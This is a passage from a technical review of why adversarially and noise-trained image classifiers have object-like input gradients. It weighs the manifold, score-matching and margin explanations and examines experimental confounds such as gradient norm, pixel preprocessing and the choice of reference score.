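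Two further experiments by Kaur and colleagues help to separate the effect of training from that of averaging. In one, they varied the number of noisy copies from 1 to 75. Using more than 20 made little difference, and images made with a single copy were only slightly less developed (one terrier, for example, had too few ears). Accurate averaging at each step is therefore unnecessary. But the noise apparently changed from step to step, so 300 steps with one copy each still average over many noise vectors. The result does not show what the network's gradient looks like without noise.

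In the other, they kept the smoothing but replaced the noise-trained network with one trained by SmoothAdv, a method that trains the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples. Earlier work had shown that SmoothAdv gives much higher certified accuracy, meaning the classifier gets more images right with a guaranteed margin. The generated images were about as good. If larger margins improved gradients in general, the SmoothAdv images should have looked better. This is only weak evidence against the margin account, because any improvement could have been too small to see, and averaging could have hidden differences between the underlying networks.

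### Three training methods and one reference

The CIFAR-10 experiment of Srinivas and colleagues is a more controlled comparison, because they used one architecture throughout and reported no averaging at prediction time. Each method had its own strength parameter: the weight $\lambda$ of the gradient-norm penalty, the noise level $\sigma$ or the radius $\varepsilon$ of the Euclidean attack. Similarity to the score still rose and then fell as strength increased under all three methods.

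The Gaussian example suggests why the curves have the same shape. For a linear classifier, a gradient-norm penalty is proportional to $\|w\|^2$, so it adds a multiple of $w$ to the equation for the best weights. The solution again points along $(S + tI)^{-1}\mu$ for some $t$. All three methods therefore move the gradient through the same sequence of directions and differ only in the training strength that produces each direction. If deep networks behave similarly, the agreement between the curves is much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

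Srinivas and colleagues did not test the noise-level prediction, because they fixed the noise level of the reference score at $\sigma = 0.5$ for CIFAR-10 and $\sigma = 1.2$ for ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They chose these values before the comparison because the resulting scores looked best. On ImageNet they used only adversarially trained networks, so there are no noise-trained networks to compare them with.

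Repeating the CIFAR-10 comparison with several references would be an easy first test. If the weak score-matching claim is right, the peak for noise training should move when the reference's noise level changes, and it should occur where the training noise level equals the reference's on the same pixel scale. The peaks for the other two methods could also move, as they would in the linear example, but the account does not predict their positions from $\lambda$ or $\varepsilon$ alone. The comparison should also use class-difference gradients and score differences.

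### A fair comparison

A better experiment would train networks at many noise levels and many Euclidean radii, keeping the architecture, data, augmentation and training time the same. Networks trained with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would form a separate group, so that the effect of the norm is visible. The matching would then proceed in three steps:

1. Clean accuracy. Pair each noise-trained network with an adversarially trained one that makes about as many errors on clean images. Otherwise, one network may simply have lost more of its response to the object.
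2. Margin. Measure the Euclidean distance to the boundary with the same attack on both networks, and keep only images that both classify correctly at nearly the same distance.
3. Gradient norm. Multiply all of one network's logits by a constant so that the average lengths of the class-difference gradients agree. This changes neither the predictions nor the margins.

The order matters because each method has only one main setting. Once that setting has been used to match accuracy, the researcher can match margins only by selecting images. Matching the median margins would not be enough, since Etmann and colleagues found that median margin and median alignment could rise together on ImageNet even when the two had no visible relation across individual images. The selected images may be unusual, so the researcher should report how many remain. Varying weight decay or adding a small gradient penalty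 would provide more candidate pairs and could reduce this problem.

Each network then needs three gradient measurements: at the clean image, at single noisy copies, and averaged over many noisy copies. The first two describe the base classifier and the third describes the smoothed one. The adversarially trained and standard networks should receive the same averaging as the noise-trained ones, because if averaging improves all of them equally, it cannot explain differences between the training methods. The averaged gradient should be compared with a difference of scores averaged over the same noisy copies.

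Certified radii cannot replace measured margins in the second step. A smoothed classifier's certified radius is a lower bound on its distance to the decision boundary, while an attack on an ordinary network finds an upper bound. Comparing the two could make networks with equal margins seem different, or hide a real difference.

Suppose the noise-trained networks match the reference at their own noise levels best, and match it better than their adversarially trained partners match any reference. That would support the weak score-matching claim and show that margin alone does not determine how closely a gradient resembles the score. The manifold account could still explain the advantage if the noise-trained gradients also had smaller off-manifold fractions, so the experiment should measure those too. If image alignment were equal within the pairs, the margin account would be right about alignment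 but could not explain the difference in similarity to the score.

If the two groups matched the score equally well, the result would be harder to interpret. The margin account predicts this, but it also happens in the linear example, where Euclidean attacks and noise produce the same classifier and all three accounts hold.

A noise-trained network's gradients might also best match a reference for a noise level other than the one used in training. This counts against the score-matching account only if the network's class probabilities on noisy images are accurate. If they are poor, the network is not close to the ideal classifier for which the identity holds. If they are accurate, the network has learned the probabilities without learning their gradients, and the weak claim fails for that network.

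## Training for one property at a time

Because a sweep over training strength changes all the proposed causes together, a researcher can learn more by training for one property directly and measuring the others. If the density fit improves while the margin stays the same, for example, the margin cannot explain any change in the gradient. If each change could be made alone, the accounts would predict the following:

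| Change made alone | Manifold account | Score-matching account | Margin account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The implied density fits the data better | No effect, unless the gradient also moves closer to the manifold | The gradient looks more like the object | No effect |
| The gradient turns towards an object-like target | The off-manifold fraction falls if the target lies along the manifold | The density fit improves if the target is a score | The margin grows if the target resembles the image |
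| The margin grows | No effect | No effect | The gradient aligns better with the image |

The prediction in the middle row runs in the opposite direction from the other two, from an object-like gradient to the supposed causes that will follow from it. Every training objective used so far changes more than one property, so interpreting the results requires separating the effects of those properties.

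### Score matching and its reverse

Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had no extra training term. The second had the score-matching objective, applied to the logit of the correct class. The third had an anti-score-matching term, which rewards a large positive Hessian trace up to a threshold, so that the training images sit in valleys of the log density. The fourth had only a penalty on the squared length of the logit gradient. All four used softplus, a smooth replacement for the ReLU, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere.

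To check the effect on the implied density, they compared its value at clean images and at the same images with Gaussian noise added. The baseline network gave the noisy images a higher density than the clean ones, and anti-score-matching made this worse. Score matching and the gradient penalty both reduced the problem.

They then generated images by gradient ascent on a logit, starting from random inputs, and measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class. This measure is called the GAN-test, and guessing would score 1%.

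| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the images were realistic, but those from the score-matched and penalised networks were smoother. These two networks also had more object-like gradients at natural images, while the anti-score-matched network had the noisiest gradients of the four.

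The GAN-test concerns images made by following gradients. For gradients at natural images, Srinivas and Fleuret used a pixel-perturbation test. They replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean pixel value and measured the network's accuracy, which should stay high if those pixels are unimportant. The score-matched and penalised networks did best and the anti-score-matched network did worst. But a network that tolerates altered images would do well on this test whatever its gradients look like. They therefore ran a second version, selecting pixels with each network's gradients but always classifying the result with the baseline network. The ranking was the same, and the baseline's accuracy fell less when pixels were selected with the score-matched and penalised networks' gradients than with its own.

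The second version removes differences in robustness between the classifiers, but the shape of the deleted region still varies. A noisy gradient scatters deletions across the image, which adds fine-grained static that standard networks are highly sensitive to. A smooth gradient deletes whole patches, so it could score better without locating the object any better. Ranking the pixels of one image by a smooth gradient taken from a different image would show how large this effect is.

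### Density fit or smoothness

The plain gradient penalty beat explicit score matching by 7 points on the GAN-test and lost less accuracy. Score matching adds the Hessian trace to the same penalty, so the term that is supposed to fit the density seems to have made the generated images worse.

Srinivas and Fleuret infer that penalised networks model the data density without being trained to, but they leave open how this happens. The rival explanation is that smoothness is enough. A network would generate better images once it stopped responding to faint noise, whether or not it modelled the data density.

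The mathematics of score matching makes the first reading harder to defend, at least in its strong form. Suppose that the squared norm receives $k$ times its usual weight. Completing the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 \log q\big) + \tfrac{k}{2}\|\nabla \log q\|^2\Big] = \tfrac{k}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_p\Big\|\nabla \log q - \tfrac{1}{k}\nabla \log p\Big\|^2 + \text{const}$$

The best gradient is then the data's score divided by $k$, so a heavier penalty shortens the gradient without changing its direction. All the information about the score's direction comes from the trace. When a network is trained with the penalty alone, only the classification loss determines the direction of its gradient, and that loss concerns differences between classes. Any implicit density modelling would therefore support only the weak score-matching claim.

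The comparison also depends on the settings. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret trained score-matched networks with 20 combinations of two weights, one for the whole objective and one for the term that stabilises the trace. The best combination reached 85.64% on the GAN-test and another reached 82.81%, both above the penalty's 80.07%. But they did not tune the penalty in the same way, which gives the best of 20 score-matched networks an advantage over a single penalised one. Seven of the 20 scored below the baseline, including one with 71.37% accuracy and a GAN-test score of 40.72%. The two networks closest in accuracy to the penalised one scored 64% and 66% on the GAN-test. The sweep shows that score matching can beat the penalty, but not that it does so at equal accuracy or with equal tuning.

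Anti-score-matching is better evidence that something other than accuracy shapes the gradient, because the anti-score-matched network classified more accurately than the score-matched one but produced much worse images. It does not settle whether density fit is the cause, because the smoothness explanation also predicts worse images. Srinivas and Fleuret estimate the trace from how much small noise raises the logit on average, so rewarding a large trace is close to rewarding sensitivity to noise.

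The density check has a similar weakness. A perfectly flat density would give noisy and clean images the same value, which would count as an improvement over the baseline even though it describes the data badly. A better check would compare each network's gradients with the score from a diffusion model. The four networks' margins would also help, but the paper does not report them. If anti-score-matching changed only the function shared by all the logits, the margins would be unchanged, and the experiment would be the clean density intervention in the first row of the table.

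### Training gradients towards chosen targets

Chan, Tay and Ong had already trained gradients directly in *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019), where robustness passed from one network to another when the second learned to have similar input gradients. This cannot show that object-like gradients produce robustness by themselves, because the first network owed its gradients to adversarial training. Ganz and colleagues removed the robust teacher. They added a term to the cross-entropy loss that rewards each class's logit gradient for pointing in a chosen direction $g(x,j)$:

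$$L(x,y) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{C}\big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla f_j(x),\, g(x,j)\big)\big]$$

Training used only clean images. They compared four kinds of target. Three have the form $g(x,j) = r_j - x$, which points from the current image $x$ towards a representative $r_j$ of class $j$:

- One image: $r_j$ is a single arbitrary training image of the class.
- Class mean: $r_j$ is the average training image of the class.
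- Nearest neighbour: $r_j$ is the closest image to $x$ among a limited sample from the class.

The fourth target is a diffusion model's class-conditional score minus its unconditional score, both at a medium noise level, because at high noise the difference depends little on the particular image.

The table gives the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and use a Euclidean radius of 0.5 or an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

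| Training | Clean accuracy | Euclidean attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Score difference | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

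Every target made the network far more robust but lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 15 points. With score differences as targets, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2 increased robustness to Euclidean attacks from 22.53% to 55.39%. Ganz and colleagues judged by eye that the gradients also became better aligned over this range.

Adding the objective to adversarial training also improved accuracy under attack. With Euclidean adversarial training, accuracy rose from 60.82% to 61.73% under the Euclidean attack and from 19.63% to 23.52% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which the network had not trained against. With TRADES, trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, accuracy rose from 43.54% to 45.78% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and from 57.41% to 62.66% under the Euclidean attack. The first gain, 0.91 points, has no error bar and could be due to chance, but the others are larger.

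Srinivas and colleagues take this work to show that alignment leads to robustness as well as the other way round. The results support that, but they are weaker evidence about which account is right. Three of the four targets are not scores, so a network can become robust without its gradients approximating one. Those three are also not tangent to the data manifold in any obvious sense. A small step towards another photograph produces a faint double exposure, and Ganz and colleagues describe a "ghosting effect" in these targets. All four targets, like photographs, consist mostly of coarse patterns.

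A toy problem from the same paper shows the link to the margin most clearly. The data lie on a line in the plane, in clusters that alternate between two classes, and the nearest-neighbour targets run exactly along the line. Standard training and the new objective both gave perfect accuracy on clean points. Under an attack of radius 15, accuracy was 0% with standard training and 75.5% with the new objective. A classifier whose boundaries cross the line at right angles, halfway between clusters, would reach about 99.9% under the same attack. Aligning the gradient with the manifold therefore enlarged the margin considerably, but not to its maximum. The margin account proposes the reverse order, in which the margin grows first and alignment follows.

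### Direction and length

Ganz and colleagues stress that their objective penalises the direction of the gradients "regardless of their norm", whereas earlier work penalised only the norm. The cosine in their objective does not depend on a gradient's length, but training with it may still make the gradients shorter.

Suppose the part of a gradient along its target has length 1, and the network needs this part to tell the classes apart. If the gradient's cosine with the target is 0.05, its total length is 20. Raising the cosine to 0.5 while keeping the part along the target unchanged reduces the total length to 2. The objective can thus shorten the gradient tenfold by shrinking the part that points elsewhere. If the network's lead over other classes stays the same, its linearized margin becomes much larger.

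Direction and length are therefore not simply rival causes, and it is more useful to ask whether the target's object-like content matters. Two controls would answer that. One replaces each class's representative with an image of static, which keeps the form of the objective but removes the object-like content. The other penalises gradient length directly, at a strength that gives the same clean accuracy. Ganz and colleagues report neither control, nor any gradient norms. They show that the result holds for several datasets and architectures, including networks without convolutions. Their nearest thing to a control is a comparison between targets, which gave different amounts of robustness. A single arbitrary image per class worked about as well as the class mean and better than the nearest neighbour, which suggests that the exact target matters less than one might expect.

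Score differences may work better than the three simpler targets simply because the network has to change its class-difference gradients to match them, so their better result is not clear evidence for the score-matching account. The simpler targets all contain the term $-x$. If $x$ and $r_j$ have equal length and are perpendicular, a gradient of $-x$ has a cosine of 0.71 with $r_j - x$. A network can therefore satisfy much of the objective by adding a large multiple of $-\|x\|^2$ to every logit, which changes no prediction and no margin. Score differences, whose probability-weighted sum is zero, have no such shared term.

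The simpler targets could also help by making the network more linear. If every logit gradient equalled $c\,(r_j - x)$ for one constant $c$, the class-difference gradients for the one-image and class-mean targets would be $c\,(r_i - r_j)$, the same at every image. The trained networks are too accurate on CIFAR-10 to be linear, so they did not match the targets in this way, but becoming more linear would still smooth the gradient and increase robustness, even if the gradient did not resemble an object.

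### The alignment penalty of Etmann and colleagues

Etmann and colleagues anticipated the difficulty in 2019. They suggested, as future work, increasing the alignment between an image and its gradient with the penalty

$$\lambda\Big(\|x\|^2\,\|\nabla f_i(x)\|^2 - \langle x, \nabla f_i(x)\rangle^2\Big)$$

which is never negative and reaches zero when the gradient is parallel to the image. They warned that the first term also penalises the network's Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output can change, so any gain in robustness might come from that instead of from alignment.

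The warning is well founded, because training would probably shrink the gradient before turning it toward the image. If $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient, the penalty equals $\lambda\|x\|^2\|\nabla f_i\|^2\sin^2\theta$, which is an ordinary gradient-norm penalty applied to every direction except the one along the image. At the start of training, the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the image. Halving its length at that point removes 75% of the penalty, while turning it 30 degrees toward the image removes 25%.

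Dividing by the squared lengths leaves $\sin^2\theta$, which depends only on direction. Ganz and colleagues later used a similar penalty, with the image itself as the target. This penalty still has the shared-function loophole, since adding a large multiple of $\|x\|^2$ to every logit would make each logit gradient nearly parallel to the image. Applying the penalty to class-difference gradients would close the loophole.

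### Penalising length alone

The opposite intervention penalises a gradient's length without constraining its direction. Ross and Doshi-Velez did this in 2017, but for years the method could not compete with adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, brought it close to adversarial training on ImageNet. They fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an attention-based image network, while penalising the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's components at clean images, which corresponds to a small $\ell_\infty$ attack. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255, the network reached 51.58% accuracy, against 56.12% for adversarial training, with about 60% of the computation.

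They trace much of the earlier failure to the ReLU. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps from one linear region to the next, so gradient descent has trouble reducing it. When they trained a ResNet50 with the penalty, robust accuracy was 6.82% with ReLUs and 30.00% with GeLUs, a smooth alternative. Under adversarial training, the same switch changed robust accuracy by only one percentage point. The older negative results therefore do not show that short gradients are insufficient for robustness. Score matching required Srinivas and Fleuret to use softplus units, which are also smooth and may have helped their gradient penalty do so well.

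Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network for direction alone. They rewarded the cosine between a logit gradient and a map of the image's edges, choosing mostly the logits of likely classes. For each network they measured how the size of the gradient at each pixel correlates with the strength of the edge there, using logarithms of both:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Edge correlation, logit gradient | Edge correlation, loss gradient |
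|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.12% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The second row strongly supports the smoothness explanation. The penalty contains no information about edges, objects or densities, yet it moved the gradient onto edges as much as adversarial training did. The manifold account can also explain this, since penalizing the gradient's length should remove the off-manifold part first. But the two robust networks' gradients differed in that the adversarially trained network had many more near-zero values, almost all in the green channel, and consistently long gradients at images it misclassified.

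Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude from the last row that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The edge map is something like the control missing from the work of Ganz and colleagues, because it is the same for every class and outlines the background as well as the object. A gradient target with no information about the class was enough for substantial robustness. This is evidence against the idea that the target has to show what distinguishes one class from another.

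It also leaves the mechanism unclear. Since the target is the same for every class, a network could match it entirely by adding the same function to all the logits, which would not change its robustness. The correlations suggest that part of the alignment came from such a function. In the other three networks the two correlations are almost equal, but in the edge-aligned network the correlation is much lower for the loss gradient, where the shared function cancels. The remaining alignment, or a reduction in gradient length, must account for the robustness. Aligning the loss gradients directly would have excluded the shared function, but the attempt did not give good results.

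### The intervention still missing

None of these experiments changes the density fit while holding the margin and gradient norm fixed. Score matching includes a penalty on the gradient norm, anti-score-matching rewards sensitivity to noise, and the direction objectives allow the norm to fall.

For single logits, such an intervention would be easy but not very informative. A researcher could freeze a classifier and add the same separately trained function $h(x)$ to every logit, fitting the implied density to the data without changing the margins. The logit gradients would probably look more like scores, but this would only confirm that $h$ can be chosen freely without affecting the margins, not that robust training gives $h$ that form.

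Class-difference gradients need a different change. Multiplying every logit by the same positive function $s(x)$ leaves the largest logit the largest, so every decision and every margin stays exactly where it was. The class-difference gradient becomes

$$s\,(\nabla f_i - \nabla f_j) + (f_i - f_j)\,\nabla s$$

If the original logits had the correct differences, the new ones generally do not, so the density fit is worse. A constant factor can restore the gradient's average length.

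This suggests training two student networks, one to reproduce class probabilities derived from a diffusion model by Bayes' rule and the other to reproduce the same probabilities after the change by $s(x)$. Choosing an $s$ that varies only with coarse patterns would keep the gradients about equally smooth. The researcher would check that the students' margins and gradient norms are equal, and repeat the comparison with many choices of $s$. If gradients looked less like the object whenever the density fit was worse, density fit would matter separately from margin and gradient norm. If they looked equally object-like with a poor fit, an accurate density would not be necessary for perceptual alignment. This could happen when $s$ depends on the image's overall contrast, because $\nabla s$ then resembles the image.

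## Confounds: gradient norm, preprocessing and the choice of reference

Training for one property at a time helps only if the later measurements isolate that property. Many of these measurements also depend on the gradient's norm, how the pixels are scaled, and which diffusion model or autoencoder serves as the reference.

### Gradient norm

Robust training usually shortens the input gradient, which weakens every response to small perturbations. Let $g$ be the gradient of one output, and let $P$ project onto a tangent space of dimension $k$ in an image space of dimension $d$. For random perturbations of small length $r$, the root-mean-square change in the output is

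$$\frac{r\,\|Pg\|}{\sqrt{k}} \ \text{ on the manifold}, \qquad \frac{r\,\|(I-P)g\|}{\sqrt{d-k}} \ \text{ off the manifold}$$

If training made $g$ ten times shorter without changing its direction, both responses would fall tenfold and their ratio would stay the same. A researcher who plotted only the off-manifold response would wrongly count the drop as evidence for the manifold account.

Srinivas and colleagues used perturbations of fixed length and recorded the unnormalised change in the network's outputs. Shorter gradients alone cannot explain their main result, because the off-manifold response fell while the on-manifold response stayed about constant. Shorter gradients could explain more of the excessive regime, where both responses fell. Incomplete training could also have contributed there, because for large gradient-norm and smoothness penalties they lowered the learning rate in proportion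 to the penalty's weight, apparently without training for longer. Noise training and adversarial training showed the same decline without this adjustment, so incomplete training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The results also depend on whether the response is measured in logits or probabilities. With two classes, a small change in the difference between the logits changes the probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. This factor is 0.105 when the predicted class leads by 2 logits and 0.000045 when it leads by 10. If robust training makes a network less confident, the same change in its logits has a larger effect on its probabilities. The on-manifold response could therefore stay constant in probabilities while falling in logits.

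Single logits have a different problem, because they include any function of the input that is added to every class's logit. Srinivas and Fleuret show that when a test deletes pixels and records the change in a logit, that change equals the log ratio of the implied densities of the altered and original images, so it need not reflect how the network tells classes apart. They recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy as well. Differences between logits cancel the shared function and avoid the flattening effect of the softmax.

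Confidence has an even larger effect on loss gradients. For two classes, let $m$ be the correct class's lead and $g$ the class-difference gradient. The length of the loss gradient is

$$\|\nabla L\| = \frac{\|g\|}{1+e^{m}}$$

Multiplying both logits by 5 when $m = 2$ makes the class-difference gradient $g$ five times longer but the loss gradient 525 times shorter. The decision boundary does not move, so the shorter loss gradient does not indicate a larger margin. The linearized margin, $m/\|g\|$, correctly stays the same.

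Dividing each loss gradient by its length solves the problem for two classes but not for more. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck, the dog-minus-cat gradient has 80% of the weight in the loss gradient. Doubling the logits raises that share to 94%, which changes the loss gradient's direction unless the two class-difference gradients are parallel. Single-precision arithmetic also rounds a probability to exactly 1 once the top logit's lead exceeds about 17, and rescaling cannot recover the lost information.

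It is safer to compare directions using class-difference gradients scaled to unit length. The results should still include the original lengths, because the margin depends on them. In tests that perturb the image, rescaling the logits to match average gradient lengths still leaves differences between individual images, so ratios of responses are preferable.

Gradient norm also affects distances between gradients. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta measured a drop in the distance between image gradients and boundary gradients, but almost all of it could arise if the gradients became twenty times shorter and the angle between them stayed the same. Measuring the angle would show whether the two gradients had become more alike in direction.

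### Thresholds and shared sensitivity

Similar gradients across separately trained robust networks would fit the manifold and score-matching accounts, which give all such networks a common target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report such similarity in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They compared four standard and four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with different architectures. For each image, they replaced every entry of the loss gradient with its sign if its absolute value exceeded $10^{-5}$, and with zero otherwise, then computed the cosine similarity between the networks' resulting maps. The similarity was near zero for any pair that included a standard network and consistently positive for pairs of robust networks.

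Wang and colleagues prefer these maps to the cosine similarity of the gradients, which they say treats all pixels as active contributors even though many have little effect on a robust network's output. This objection seems mistaken, because an entry close to zero adds almost nothing to an inner product. The maps are more vulnerable to small entries, since an entry just above the threshold counts as much as the largest one.

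A fixed threshold also makes the result depend on gradient length. Suppose two networks' gradients have their largest tenth of entries in the same positions with the same signs, and the signs of all other entries are unrelated. If every entry passes the threshold, the maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. If both gradients shrink until only the largest tenth passes, the similarity is 1, although neither gradient has changed direction. Wang and colleagues found that the entries of robust networks' gradients cluster more tightly around zero, so this effect could account for part of the contrast. Keeping the same fraction of entries in every map would remove the effect.

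Their attack results avoid this problem because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Attacks made on a standard ResNet50 fooled a robust ResNet50 in 0.4% of cases, while attacks made on one robust network fooled another in 5.8% of cases on average. This suggests that robust networks share something that standard ones lack. But attacks made on the robust ResNet50 fooled the standard one almost as often (5.6%). The robust pairs stand out from this case only when each rate is divided by the success rate of a direct attack on the target, which was 100% for the standard ResNet50 and between 14% and 42% for the robust networks. The robust pairs then average about 18%, compared with 5.6% for attacks from the robust ResNet50 to the standard one.

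### The origin and scale of the pixels

Etmann and colleagues point out that image alignment is not invariant to colour space, shifts or normalisation. A two-pixel image, $(0.9, 0.7)$, shows how large the effect can be. A linear classifier labels it by whether the first pixel exceeds 0.5, so the classifier's gradient points along $(1, 0)$. Typical preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and then divides by 0.25. The classifier's weights can compensate for both steps, so every image keeps its label.

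| Pixel values | Image | Image alignment | Margin | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.79 |
| After subtracting 0.5 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| After also dividing by 0.25 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.89 |

Dividing pixel values by 0.25 multiplies both the alignment and the margin by four, so the two could rise together across networks with different pixel scales even if nothing else changed. Cosine similarity, which is the alignment divided by the length of the image vector, removes this shared scale but still depends on the choice of origin.

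The origin matters more to the margin account. Alignment equals margin in the last two rows only because subtracting 0.5 moved the origin onto the decision boundary. In the original pixel values, the same classifier has a bias of −0.5 and the equality fails. The equality that motivates the account therefore depends on where the researcher puts zero.

Without centring, even a featureless gradient can appear well aligned. If a photograph's pixels have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its cosine similarity with a gradient that brightens every pixel equally is 0.89. Subtracting the photograph's mean reduces this to zero. Etmann and colleagues note that if the image and gradient are centred and the image has unit length, alignment is the absolute value of their Pearson correlation. A signed correlation, with means subtracted separately for each image and colour channel, would be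 a better measure because it also keeps the sign that alignment discards.

Scaling coordinates by different amounts also changes the gradient's direction. If preprocessing divides coordinate $i$ by $s_i$, the gradient's entry for the new coordinate is $s_i$ times the old entry. The usual scales for ImageNet's colour channels, 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, are so similar that they would rotate a gradient with equal entries by only about half a degree. Standardising patterns that vary by very different amounts has a much larger effect.

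Rescaling the inputs can reverse which classifier's gradient is better aligned with the class mean, without changing either classifier's predictions. In the three-coordinate Gaussian example, the standard classifier's gradient points along $(1, 10, 100)$ and has a cosine similarity of 0.03 with the class mean, compared with 0.995 for the classifier trained with noise variance 1. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns both the standard gradient and the class mean into $(1, 1, 1)$, so the standard classifier's similarity rises to 1, while the noise-trained classifier's falls to 0.59.

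A researcher can prevent such reversals by treating the preprocessing as the network's first layer and differentiating with respect to the original pixels. The reference score has to be in the same coordinates, because its entries rescale as the gradient's do. Using the original pixels is still a convention, but researchers usually set perturbation sizes in those values.

### Turning a gradient into a picture

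Gradient entries can be negative and have no fixed range, so displaying them requires choosing how to map them to grey levels. Etmann and colleagues scaled each gradient separately to fill the range from 0 to 255. This removes differences in length but makes the contrast depend on the most extreme entries. If one entry is 50 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, the rest occupy only about 10 of the 256 grey levels, and any structure in them nearly disappears. Clipping the extreme entries makes that structure visible again. A robust gradient could therefore look clearer simply because it has fewer outliers.

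Taking absolute values can make an object appear where the signed gradient looks like noise. Suppose the gradient's entries are larger in magnitude on a dog than on the background, but their signs are random. A picture of the signed gradient shows stronger noise on the dog, while a picture of the absolute values shows a bright silhouette. The silhouette shows where the network is sensitive, but not that following the gradient would add anything dog-like, as the score-matching account requires. Checking that requires the signs, which the absolute values discard.

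Similar problems affect LPIPS, the measure that Srinivas and colleagues used to compare gradients with scores. Its designers built it to compare photographs with distorted copies, so the evidence that it matches human perception may not extend to gradients. It relies on features that AlexNet learned from photographs, which look unlike the noisy gradients of a standard network. LPIPS similarity might therefore rise during robust training mainly because the gradient becomes less noisy, whether or not it approaches the score.

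Cosine similarity has a different weakness. It penalises small shifts of fine patterns far more than the same shifts of coarse ones. If a pattern alternates between 1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, shifting it by one pixel gives a cosine similarity of −1 with the original. A wave that repeats every 16 pixels still has a similarity of 0.92 after the same shift. Small errors of position therefore lower the similarity less for smooth gradients than for fine-grained ones.

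Using both measures would help, provided that every gradient and score goes through the same conversion. The conversion should map zero to mid-grey and give all the resulting images the same overall contrast. The researcher should also compute LPIPS between the negative of each gradient and the score. If the negative is about as similar to the score as the gradient is, LPIPS is detecting shared outlines and cannot support the claim that the gradient points towards more probable images.

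### The reference score

Srinivas and colleagues chose the noise levels of their reference scores for visual quality before the LPIPS comparison, so they could not have picked the values that gave the highest similarity. But because they chose the reference for its looks, any gradient that looks similar will score well, which could falsely favour the score-matching account. The position of the peak also depends on the choice of reference, as in the Gaussian example, so the same classifier could look Bayes-aligned by one reference and excessively robust by another.

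The noise level also affects how reliable the estimate is. Noise at their CIFAR-10 level, $\sigma = 0.5$, typically moves an image a distance of about 28, and noise at their reduced ImageNet level, $\sigma = 1.2$, moves a 64 by 64 colour image about 133. A denoiser trained at these levels almost never receives a clean image at the same setting. The score of the noisy density is defined at a clean image, but the diffusion model may estimate it poorly there.

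For full-size ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues reduced each image to 64 by 64 pixels and used the diffusion model trained at that size. The classifier's gradient is 224 by 224, so either it or the score has to be resized before the two can be compared directly. Shrinking the gradient keeps only about 8% of its frequency components and discards most of the fine noise visible in standard gradients. Enlarging the score produces a reference with no fine detail, which favours smooth gradients. Their experiment on reduced ImageNet avoids this problem, so it is better evidence.

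A researcher could repeat the comparison at several noise levels and use a second, separately trained diffusion model to estimate the highest similarity the comparison could be expected to show. If the two diffusion models' scores have a similarity of only 0.7, a classifier whose gradients reach 0.65 is close to that limit.

### The reference manifold

An estimated tangent space, including its dimension, depends on the autoencoder used to estimate it. On average, a tangent space of dimension $k$ contains a share $k/d$ of a random direction's squared length, where $d$ is the input dimension. For 128 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, this chance level is 4.2%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. Doubling the tangent dimension to 256 would double the chance level, and adding directions to a tangent space cannot reduce a gradient's share in it. Shares from different autoencoders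 are therefore comparable only alongside their chance levels.

Papers may also report shares of the length instead of the squared length, which gives larger numbers. For example, a chance share of 4.2% of the squared length is 20% of the length. If the 0.31 and 0.68 that Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues reported for a standard and a robust model are ratios of lengths, they correspond to 10% and 46% of the squared length.

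The autoencoder may also favour smooth gradients. Images vary most in their coarse patterns, so reproducing these reduces its reconstruction error most, and its tangent directions will tend to be coarse too. If they all lay within the lowest 11 by 11 block of frequencies in each colour channel (363 dimensions in total), a random gradient within the same block would have, on average, 128/363, or 35%, of its squared length in the tangent space. That is more than eight times the ordinary chance level, even though the gradient contains no information about the image.

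Swapping the tangent spaces would reveal this effect. The researcher would project each gradient onto the tangent space at its own image and onto the one at an unrelated image, then compare the share of the gradient that lies in each. If the shares are about equal, the test is detecting smoothness or some other property common to all the tangent spaces. The manifold account predicts a larger share at the gradient's own image. Repeating the comparison with autoencoders of different sizes and designs would show whether the result depends on the choice of autoencoder.

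### Smoothness

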